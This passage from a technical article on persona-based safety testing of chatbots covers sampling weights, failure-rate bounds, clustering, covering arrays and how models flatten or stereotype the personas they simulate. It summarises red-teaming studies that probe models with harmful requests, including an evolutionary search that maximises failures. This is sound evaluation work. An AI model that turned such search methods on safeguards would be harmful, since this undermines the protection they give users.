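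Estimates become unreliable when a few weights are very large. Suppose one kind of user accounts for 30% of real use but comes up only once in 960 draws. Each conversation with that kind of user then has a weight of 288. A sample of 1,000 contains about one, and if the model fails in it, the estimated failure rate rises by 29 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with earlier methods that weighted each test question individually, based on how uncertain a small model was about it. When the small model was confident about a question that was difficult for the large model, that question's weight dominated the estimate. These methods did not beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues instead sampled uniformly within a few large groups, so that every question in a group had the same weight. Persona testers can similarly weight on a few attributes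 rather than on exact combinations.

A bound from a suite with no failures also becomes weaker when applied to real users. The real failure rate is the sum of [w(x)/q(x)] · q(x) · f(x), so it can't exceed the failure rate under the table multiplied by the largest weight. With the four groups drawn equally often, 1,000 tests without a failure therefore guarantee a real failure rate below 2.8 × 0.3%, or 0.84%. Bounding each group separately from its roughly 250 tests, then averaging the bounds by share of users, would give a needlessly high 1.2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result increasingly conservative.

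These standard errors and bounds all assume that the real shares are known exactly. If the smallest group turned out to be 4% of users instead of 2%, and the largest group two percentage points smaller, the overall rate would be 0.73% instead of 0.53%, a difference larger than the standard error under equal or Neyman allocation. Chen, Tse and Yu note that the shares are hard to know because a new product has no record of use, usage changes over time, and different customers use the same product differently. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the rate for each group, so that an operator with a different mix of users can apply its own weights.

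### Several prompts from one persona

The formulas so far assume independent draws, but testers often use each persona for several prompts because creating one takes some effort. Results from the same persona tend to be similar. If the chatbot misreads a man's short, misspelled messages about warfarin, it will probably also misread his messages about insulin.

The *intra-persona correlation* ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two results from the same persona are no more alike than results from different personas, and 1 if they are always identical. With m prompts per persona, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 personas with 10 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The 1,000 tests are then worth about 357 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.67 times what the simple formula gives. If all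 1,000 tests pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.8%, not 0.3%. Kaur notes that using the effective number of tests this way is an approximation, because the design effect describes only the variance, not the whole distribution.

For the same total of 1,000 tests and the same correlation, the number of personas makes a large difference.

| Personas | Prompts per persona | Design effect | Effective tests |
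|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 20 | 50 | 10.8 | 93 |

Adding prompts to existing personas soon helps very little. A set of 100 personas can never provide more information than 500 independent tests (100/0.2), however many prompts each persona receives.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but measurements on other grouped tests suggest it is not extreme. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouping. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the uncorrected one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, which has many questions about each of several hundred passages, the ratio was 3.05. Evaluators often skip this correction. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting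 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

MGSM also shows that reused prompts cause the same problem as reused personas. If 100 personas all ask the same ten questions, the 1,000 results cover only ten questions, and an unusually easy question affects 100 results. Drawing a new context for every conversation avoids this.

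Running the same prompt several times helps only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and adding more answers can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Repeated answers can also make it unclear what a result measures. Kaur discusses a safety report in which a developer counted failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses to each. This supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause a failure. The share of responses that fail, which is what matters to users, can't be calculated because the developer did not publish the number of failed responses.

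Correcting for clustering requires enough personas. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, below which even corrected standard errors tend to be too small. A suite of 20 personas is well below that minimum, and adding prompts does not help. The correction matters when the personas stand in for a larger population, but not for claims about only those 20 personas, which few testers want to make.

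### The limits of the attribute table

Survey statisticians call the list they draw a sample from the *sampling frame*. A survey that draws names from a telephone directory can't reach people who aren't in it. For randomized personas, the frame is every persona that the attribute table and its drawing rules can produce. Random drawing keeps the tester from picking among the listed values, but the tester still decides which values to list.

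More elaborate designs, too, can only ensure coverage of listed values. A covering array, for instance, guarantees that certain combinations of those values appear in a suite.

A tester can at least calculate how much the missing users might affect the failure rate. Choi and colleagues bound the results for unchecked answers by assuming first that all of them are wrong and then that all are right, and the same reasoning works for users outside the table. Suppose 5% of real users have some characteristic that the table lacks, and the failure rate among the rest is at most 0.3%. If the model fails with every missing user, the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. Increasing the suite from 1,000 tests to a million would lower that figure only to about 5%.

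Hamlet and Taylor saw the same difficulty in software testing. They wrote that partition testing "can be no better than the information that defines its subdomains". For any program, some partition would expose every fault, but a tester would have to know the faults already to find that partition.

The share of missing users is easier to measure than their failure rate. An operator with access to real conversations could take a random sample of 300 and check whether the table could have produced each user and situation. If the table could have produced all 300, then by the rule of three, the share it can't produce is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this check misses anything that doesn't show in the text, so a deaf user who never mentions being deaf would count as covered even if the table left out deafness.

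## Combinatorial testing of persona attributes

Drawing personas at random leaves it to chance which attributes appear together. This matters when a model handles each attribute on its own but fails when two or three are combined. *Combinatorial testing*, a method from software engineering, selects tests so that every small combination is guaranteed to appear.

### Failures that need a combination

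In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures by swapping words in existing texts. GPT-3.5 classified one text, a film review that mentioned "people" and "British moviegoers", as negative. The label stayed negative when either "people" became "trans women" or "British" became "Pakistani", but it became positive when both changes were made. A tester who varied one attribute at a time would have concluded that neither affected the label.

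The team tested 18 models, most of them small classifiers for legal texts, and varied race, gender and body in pairs. In 16.6% of the cases where a double change altered a model's answer, neither change alone did so. The share was 18% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for Llama 2. There is also some evidence that a second attribute can hide a failure. Of 70,630 single changes that altered an answer, 11,705 had no corresponding double change that also altered it. These percentages may not apply to conversations, because a changed label on a borderline film review is a much less serious failure than dangerous medical advice.

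The man who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin could expose a failure of this kind. His basic English makes the message hard to interpret, his habit of playing down symptoms hides the warning signs, and the two medicines are dangerous together. A chatbot might handle any two of these correctly and fail only when all three are combined.

### Covering every pair with 16 personas

Dropping one attitude from the earlier attribute table and adding a setting gives five attributes with four values each.

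| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34 | 35–59 | 60–74 | 75 or over |
| English | native | fluent | intermediate | basic |
| Attitude | neutral | anxious | distrustful | minimizing |
| Task | understand a symptom | combine two medicines | dose a child | decide whether to go to hospital |
| Setting | clinic website by day | messaging app at night | hospital ward before discharge | tablet in a pharmacy |

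This makes 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. For brevity, each one counts as a persona, although the task and setting belong to the context.

The five attributes form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 value pairs. They also form ten triples, each with 64 combinations, which makes 640 value triples. The *t-way coverage* of a test suite is the share of all such combinations of t values that appear in at least one test. A *covering array* is a suite with 100% t-way coverage.

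Covering arrays can be small because each persona contains ten pairs. Sixteen personas can therefore cover at most 160 pairs, and the following set covers all 160. Each cell is one persona, and its three digits give the attitude, task and setting.

| | Native | Fluent | Intermediate | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1 1 1 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 | 2 3 4 |
| 35–59 | 2 2 2 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 | 1 4 3 |
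| 60–74 | 3 3 3 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 | 4 1 2 |
| 75 or over | 4 4 4 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 | 3 2 1 |

The persona aged 60–74 with basic English nearly matches the man from the earlier example, playing down his symptoms and writing at night, but he asks about a symptom instead of combining two medicines. Each pair of basic English, minimizing and combining two medicines appears in a different persona, but no persona has all three. The 16 personas contain only 160 of the 640 triples, so their three-way coverage is 25%. A well-chosen set of 64 personas, the minimum possible, covers every triple exactly once.

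Random personas cover fewer combinations. Each draw has a 1 in 16 chance of including a given pair, so the chance that 16 draws all miss it is (15/16)^16, or 35.6%. On average, 16 random personas therefore miss 160 × 0.356, or about 57 pairs, and 64 random personas miss 640 × (63/64)^64, or about 234 triples. A tester would need about 125 random personas for a 95% chance of covering every pair, and about 600 for the same chance of covering every triple.

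Coverage figures depend on what the tester counts. The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an example with four tests of four yes/no attributes. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible value pairs, or 79%. But only two of the six attribute pairs appear with all four combinations of values, so by a stricter definition the coverage is 33%.

### How algorithms build covering arrays

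The 16-persona grid comes from an algebraic formula that works only for certain numbers of attributes and values. For other numbers, testers use algorithms that usually produce somewhat larger arrays. Two popular families are AETG (Automatic Efficient Test Generator) and IPO (in-parameter-order).

AETG is a greedy method that adds one test at a time. It starts with a list of all 160 pairs, generates several candidate personas, and keeps the one that contains the most pairs still on the list. It crosses those pairs off and repeats until the list is empty. The first persona removes ten pairs, but the last few may remove only one or two each, because no remaining persona contains more of the missing pairs.

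IPO adds one attribute at a time. It starts with a row for each of the 16 combinations of age and English. It then gives each row an attitude, choosing the one that adds the most new pairs with age and English. If some pairs are still missing, it adds rows for them. It does the same for task and then setting.

An early choice can make later steps harder. Suppose IPO gives the four English levels the attitudes 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first age group, then 2, 3, 4, 1 in the second, 3, 4, 1, 2 in the third and 4, 1, 2, 3 in the last. These 16 rows cover every pair so far, but no assignment of tasks to them covers the remaining pairs, so the algorithm has to add rows that a better choice of attitudes would have avoided.

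The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t attributes grows quickly with t but slowly with the total number of attributes. For n attributes with v values each, it is roughly proportional to v^t · log n. Using ACTS, NIST's free tool, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei needed 30 tests to cover every pair of values for ten four-valued attributes, and 37 for 20 such attributes. Those 20 attributes allow more than a trillion possible personas, but 209 tests covered every combination of values for any three attributes, and 1,126 did so for any four.

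Covering arrays have less of an advantage over random drawing when the table has more attributes. The chance that 209 random personas include a particular triple is the same whether the table has five attributes or 20, but the covering array has to grow with the table. With 20 attributes, a random suite of 209 tests covered 96.4% of triples. A tester looking for one failure gains little by raising that coverage to 100%, but the difference matters more when there are many failures to find. If 50 failures each depended on a different triple, and the chances were independent, the random suite would have a 16% chance (0.964^50) of including all 50 triples.

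### When a triple triggers a failure only sometimes

A covering array guarantees that a triple appears, but the model may not fail when it does. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice only to personas with basic English who play down their symptoms and ask about combining two medicines. If it always fails with them, running the 64-persona array is certain to reveal the failure. A random persona has this triple with probability 1/64, so a tester would need at least 191 random personas, about three times as many, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, because (63/64)^191 is just under 0.05.

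If the chatbot fails with this triple only 20% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in k passes through the array is 0.8^k, because each pass contains the triple once. This first falls below 5% at k = 14, or 14 × 64 = 896 tests. A random test fails with probability 0.2/64, or 0.3125%, and (1 − 0.003125)^n first falls below 5% at n = 958, so the array saves only about 6% of the tests.

| Chance of failure when the triple appears | Passes through the array | Tests with the array | Random tests for a 95% chance |
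|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 64 | 191 |
| 50% | 5 | 320 | 382 |
| 20% | 14 | 896 | 958 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,776 | 3,834 |

The array removes random variation in how often the triple appears. In 64 random tests, the triple appears once on average, but sometimes not at all and sometimes two or three times. Removing that variation helps a lot when one appearance is enough to expose the failure. When it takes about 14 appearances, random drawing produces roughly the right number anyway, and most of the remaining variation comes from how the chatbot responds.

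This is the same pattern as in stratified sampling. An array that contains each triple exactly once gives proportional allocation for every choice of three attributes at the same time. Chen and Yu's proof applies, so the array never does worse than random drawing at finding a failure that depends on three attributes.

A tester who makes several passes can use a different set of 64 personas each time. For yes/no attributes, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that an array still covers every pair after exchanging an attribute's two values or swapping two columns. Relabeling the values of four-valued attributes also preserves coverage. With a new random relabeling for each pass, the dangerous triple appears with different ages and settings, which helps if some of them hide the failure. Random relabeling also gives every persona an equal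 chance of appearing in a pass, so the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for personas drawn from a table in which all values are equally likely.

### How many factors trigger software faults

Covering all pairs or triples is worthwhile only if most failures depend on at most two or three factors. NIST began to investigate this in 1999, using records of real software faults. The best-known study, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), analyzed 329 error reports from a large scientific data system under development at NASA. It counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each fault, and compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server.

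Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later put these results together with two others. The table gives the percentage of failures that can be triggered by no more than the stated number of factors.

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
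| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six factors, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, though this does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing all pairs of factors alone would have caught 97% of the medical device faults but only 53% of those in the aircraft collision-avoidance software.

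The evidence has some weaknesses. Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. The browser and server reports were sometimes unclear about which conditions were necessary, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so some of the high numbers may be overestimates. But records of known faults leave out faults that nobody has triggered yet, and these may need more factors. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

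### Why language models may not follow the same rule

The way conventional programs branch could explain the interaction rule. Faulty code after a branch, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", runs only when the branch's conditions hold. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report data on 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software, of which 74% involved a single variable and 98% involved three or fewer. Faults that require many variables to trigger them will be rare if few branches combine that many.

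A language model calculates the probability of each next word from the whole conversation, not through hand-written branches for age or command of English, so any detail can raise or lower the chance of a failure. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time with an easy persona, and each of five difficult values doubles that rate. A persona with three of them fails 8% of the time, and one with all five fails 32% of the time. No particular pair or triple triggers the failure, and the persona with all five difficult values is the most important one to test. An array that covers every triple with 64 of the 1,024 possible personas has only a 1 in 16 chance of including it.

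Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also state two conditions under which covering combinations comes close to exhaustive testing. The variables must have a small set of distinct values, and the software's behavior must not depend on complex sequences of events. Conversations violate both conditions. "Combine two medicines" is a single value in the table, but it stands for thousands of possible drug pairs. The chatbot's fifth reply may depend on everything in the first four.

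The open-ended details also introduce chance before the chatbot replies. If a model writes the personas' messages and picks a dangerous pair of drugs one time in five, the triple will trigger a failure at most 20% of the time, even if the chatbot mishandles every dangerous pair. Each pass needs newly written messages, because sending the same message 14 times wouldn't change which drugs it names.

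### Impossible personas

Some combinations of values make no sense. In the example table, a persona can be on a hospital ward while deciding whether to go to hospital. Excluding that pair of values removes 64 of the 1,024 personas.

The 16-persona array contains that pair once, in a neutral persona aged 35–59 with basic English. Deleting this persona would also remove nine valid pairs, such as basic English with a neutral attitude. The tester can instead replace it with two personas, one with the same task but a different setting, and one with the same setting but a different task. The resulting 17 personas cover all 159 valid pairs. No set of 16 can do so, so ruling out a pair makes the smallest array larger even though it leaves one fewer pair to cover.

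With many rules, such repairs become difficult. Serra and colleagues focus on yes/no attributes, where the smallest array that covers all pairs has a known size if every pair is possible. For example, six tests are enough for ten attributes. Once some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Rules can also combine to forbid pairs that nobody listed. If only adults can drive and only drivers can be truckers, the rules exclude child truckers.

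Serra and colleagues developed what they describe as the first exact method for this problem based on integer programming, along with a faster approximate method that often finds the smallest array too. Both matched or beat the methods they compared them with. The work covers only pairs of yes/no attributes, but persona tables usually include attributes with several values. General-purpose tools can handle those but don't guarantee the smallest array. For personas this hardly matters, since running a few extra conversations takes less effort than finding the smallest array. Random drawing is simpler still, because the tester can discard an impossible persona and draw again.

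Deciding which combinations to forbid is harder. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), rules remove only two of 36 combinations, but a persona designer may be tempted to remove many more. For instance, ruling out people over 75 who ask about a child's dose would exclude grandparents looking after a sick child. A safe policy is to forbid only logically impossible combinations and keep unusual ones, because testers are most likely to have overlooked unusual users.

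### Applications to neural networks and language models

Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to neural networks by combining distortions of the input, such as several kinds of damage to an image, or by treating the network's internal activity as the set of attributes. *RACC* (2026), an example of the second approach, measures which combinations of concepts a set of harmful prompts activates inside a language model. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on coverage in neural networks and listed the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that covering arrays ensure that interactions appear in the tests but do not predict how those interactions affect the model.

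Few studies apply combinatorial testing directly to language model prompts. Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023), in *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, replaced words in yes/no questions with synonyms so that every pair of synonyms appeared in some version, then used the questions to test two early models, T5 and LLaMA. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) proposes selecting combinations of factors in a similar way when each test case requires manual work and human evaluation. Covering arrays suit this situation because avoiding repetition helps most when a tester can run only 16 or 64 cases.

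Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) knew of only two earlier applications of combinatorial testing to language models when they wrote *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. They tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer to a multiple-choice question when its four options were reordered. The options can be reordered in 23 ways, but six are enough to place any three options in every possible relative order. With these six, the model gave inconsistent answers to 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions.

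On four subjects, the team also ran all 23 orders. The six selected orders caught between 78% and 100% of the questions that the full set caught, with about a quarter of the tests. That is a useful reduction, but the team did not compare the selected orders with six random ones. If a question's answer changes in five of the 23 orders, six random orders have an 82% chance of including at least one of those five.

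The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question with its options in the same order. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore suggest that arrays for language models may need to include each combination more than once. In covering-array theory, this number is the index, λ, which is 1 in conventional software testing. In the medical example, detecting a failure that occurs 20% of the time would require an index of 14.

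*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) made the most useful comparison with random drawing. It described each test message by features such as topic, politeness, slang, persuasion technique and speech-recognition errors, and had a model write the message. Most of these features concern how a user writes, so they overlap with persona attributes. It tested six language models with harmful requests, and also tested two car navigation assistants, one of them from BMW.

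The team compared random selection of feature combinations with a method based on four-way interactions and an evolutionary search that recombined the features of earlier tests with the worst results. To measure variety, they grouped similar failures into clusters and calculated the share of clusters each method reached. Random and four-way testing never differed by more than two percentage points in ten comparisons. Both reached 96% of the clusters in the safety tests of GPT-5-Chat, and they reached 87% and 88%, respectively, on one of the navigation assistants.

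This tie is unsurprising given the earlier arithmetic. Each run had about 1,000 tests, and the navigation assistants had 13 features. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, a four-way array for 15 four-valued attributes needs 940 tests, and the same number of random tests covers 97.5% of the combinations. Failures were also common, so finding them didn't require testing one rare combination.

The evolutionary search made a larger difference, producing 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative in the safety tests and 2.5 times in the navigation tests. However, on four of the six models in the safety tests, it reached fewer clusters than random drawing did. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, it reached 79% of clusters, while random drawing reached 89%. A tester who wants many failures should therefore let earlier results guide the search, but one who wants many kinds of failure may do better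 to draw at random.

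## How language models flatten the personas they are given

The target model receives only the messages that another model wrote while playing each persona, and those messages may leave out some of the attributes that a covering array or a random draw gave the persona.

If the simulating model always conveyed the traits it was given, one pass through the 64-persona array would be certain to reveal a failure that always occurs when a user with basic English and a minimizing attitude asks about combining two medicines. If the model conveys the basic English only half the time and, independently, the minimizing attitude only half the time, the chance falls to 25%. A tester who draws personas at random would then need 766 of them, instead of 191, for a 95% chance of revealing the failure.

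Language models tend to invent similar personas. They also tend to play personas alike even when the descriptions differ widely, which is called persona collapse. Drawing attributes at random prevents the first problem for every attribute in the table, but it does not prevent persona collapse.

### Personas that a model invents

For *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5, to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" at a time until each model had produced 10,000 distinct profiles. Every profile had a name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and the team measured how strongly each of these was associated with the profile's social class, education level, occupation and main interest. They used Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for independent attributes to 1 for the strongest possible association. They then rescaled the results so that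 values above 1 exceed the usual threshold for a large effect.

The average score over the 16 pairs ranged from 0.68 for GPT-4o to 0.97 for GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-5 scored 0.95. The pair of ethnicity and occupation averaged 1.09 across the models. Ministral-3B gave 24% of its lesbian personas jobs in health care. Prompting the models to avoid bias produced no significant improvement for any pair.

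If a tester draws each attribute independently, these associations are zero apart from chance. Ethnicity and occupation are somewhat correlated in real populations, and Cao and colleagues did not compare their scores with a census, so we can't tell from the scores how far the models depart from reality. The associations matter more for support coverage, because combinations that contradict a stereotype will be rare in the output whether or not they are rare among people.

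The skew can be more extreme when a model has little information about a person. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes/no answers about matters such as mood and talkativeness. The models had to describe a person who matched each questionnaire and add eight further attributes, including age, gender, race and religion. The table gives average shares over ten repetitions.

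| Model | White | Most common gender | Most common religious position | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | female, 91% | agnostic, 91% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | male, 45% | agnostic, 85% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | female, 88% | agnostic, 99.9% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | male, 100% | Christian, 76% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | male, 78% | Christian, 61% | 99.98% |

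None of these populations included a Muslim or a Jew, so mixing personas from all five models would still have left both groups out. A larger sample from one model would not have helped much either, because the results barely changed between runs. Across the ten repetitions with GPT-4o, the share of white personas had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also has no human answers to compare with, because GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires for a simulated population modeled on 655 young women and 171 young men. Even so, it is striking that Llama 3.2 3B produced 826 men when most of the simulated respondents were women.

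The models preserved the traits they were given. When the invented personas retook the questionnaire, those from GPT-4o scored an average of 2.16 out of 6 for extraversion, compared with 2.26 in the original answers. The models filled in everything else with defaults, some of which were stereotypes. When Amidei and colleagues raised the psychoticism score on every questionnaire to the maximum, the share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude. Psychoticism is a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior, and the team knew of no research linking it to non-binary identity.

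The same thing can happen to randomized personas when the attribute table leaves something out. If a table lists age, level of English and attitude but not religion or family, those two depend on whichever model writes the description.

### What changes as the model writes more

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured the effect of leaving more of the description to a model. They built four kinds of persona, about a million in all, with six open models:

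- The simplest had only an age, sex, race and state, which the team drew from US census data without using a model.
- In the second kind, a model added education, income, occupation and similar facts, mostly from fixed lists.
- The third kind also had subjective details such as political views, personality scores, hobbies and quirks.
- For the fourth, a model wrote a free-form description of a person who fit the census draw.

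A model then read each persona and chose a candidate in a presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the census-only personas came closest to the actual 2024 result. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more, and with free-form descriptions every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift. The census attributes and the voting model stayed the same, so the added text must account for the shift.

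The personas gave Democrats a majority in every state, though not necessarily a unanimous vote, and their answers drifted on other topics too. As the model wrote more, personas increasingly preferred a costlier, cleaner car to a cheaper one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Nobody had asked real people these questions, so the answers show that preferences shifted but not whether they became less accurate. The direction of the drift also depends on the model. Yi-34B, which Li and colleagues tested separately, leaned clearly to the right.

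For safety testing, the tone of the descriptions may matter more than their politics. The descriptions became more positive as the model wrote more of them. In the free-form personas from Florida, "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent, while words for hardship or social difficulty were absent. People in difficulty are among the users a safety tester most needs to simulate. Drawing four attributes at random doesn't ensure that such people appear if a model then writes a cheerful biography around each draw.

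Models also write less varied prompts than people do, even when they write for many different personas. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two collections of human-written prompts, Dolly and no_robots, with two that models wrote for personas from PersonaHub, a very large public set of model-written personas.

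They used five measures of variety. The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression, so repetitive text scores higher. The grammar ratio is the same calculation applied to the text's sequence of parts of speech. N-gram diversity is the share of word sequences that are distinct, and self-repetition reflects how often long sequences recur in different texts. The homogenization score uses a language model to estimate how similar the texts are. Higher scores mean less variety on every measure except n-gram diversity.

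| Prompts | Compression | Grammar | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| no_robots (people) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| PersonaHub (model) | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 (model) | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both model-written collections did worse than both human ones on every measure, so large numbers of personas did not bring the variety up to the human level. The comparison doesn't show that personas reduce variety, because it includes no prompts that a model wrote without personas.

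### Giving 1,144 random personas to eight models

To isolate the second loss, researchers need personas that no model invented. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 random combinations of attributes from a table with 26 dimensions. These included age, country, religion, occupation, social class, disability, criminal record, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Human annotators then removed 856 combinations (43%) as incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas. They kept unusual combinations, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

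Eight models played every persona in three tasks. Four were general-purpose models, and the other four had been trained specifically for role-play, either by developers or by the team. In the first task, each persona rated the 44 statements of a standard personality questionnaire from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In the second, it responded to 131 moral dilemmas on a similar scale, and in the third, it wrote three self-introductions. The team compared the models' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States who had answered as themselves.

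Each set of 44 answers is a point in 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. The team described each cloud's shape with three measures based on distances between points.

*Coverage* is the share of human respondents who have a simulated persona nearby:

Coverage = (1/N) · Σ_j 1[d(h_j, G) ≤ r_k(h_j)].

Here N is the number of human respondents, h_j is the point for person j, and G is the set of simulated personas. The term d(h_j, G) is the distance from person j to the nearest simulated persona, and r_k(h_j) is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other person. The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A coverage of 0.16 means that 84% of the respondents have no simulated persona within the distance to their k-th nearest human neighbor.

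The *Hopkins statistic* measures clustering within the simulated population. The researcher picks m random locations in the region the population occupies and m random personas from the population, then calculates

H = Σ u_t / (Σ u_t + Σ w_t),

where u_t is the distance from random location t to the nearest persona, and w_t is the distance from sampled persona t to the nearest other persona. If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clusters, most random locations fall in empty space, so u_t is large, w_t is small, and H approaches 1. Personas spaced out like a grid push H toward 0.

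*Local intrinsic dimensionality* estimates in how many independent directions the points around a given point vary. If r_ℓ is the distance from point x to its ℓ-th nearest neighbor, then

LID(x) = −[(1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{ℓ=1}^{k−1} ln(r_ℓ / r_k)]^(−1).

Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbors along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. In high dimensions, most of the neighbors within a given radius therefore lie close to its edge, so the ratios r_ℓ/r_k are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is large. An estimate of 14.4 corresponds to neighbors that are typically 93% as far away as the k-th one, and an estimate of 5.1 to neighbors that are typically 82% as far away.

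The measures complement one another. For example, a population that lies along a single curved line can pass close to most people and so have high coverage, but measuring its dimensionality would reveal the flattening.

### Results on the personality questionnaire

The last two columns concern the Big Five levels in the persona descriptions. Fidelity is the rank correlation between a persona's assigned level and its questionnaire score. The trait gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within each group.

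| | Coverage | Hopkins | Dimensionality | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
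| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more clustered than the human one and had about half its dimensionality or less. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, answered 3 on 83.7% of the statements and never used 2 or 4. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, gave answers that varied in more directions than the human ones, but they barely followed the personas and were close to those of only 6% of the people.

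The other seven had a dimensionality between 4.6 and 7.3, close to the number of Big Five traits. The questionnaire measures those five traits, and each description stated their levels, so a model could answer from these five values and ignore the other 21 attributes. Part of the clustering may also come from the table, which allowed only three levels per trait. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by giving Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 human respondents and mapping its answers. Those answers also formed separate clusters, while the people's own answers spread out evenly.

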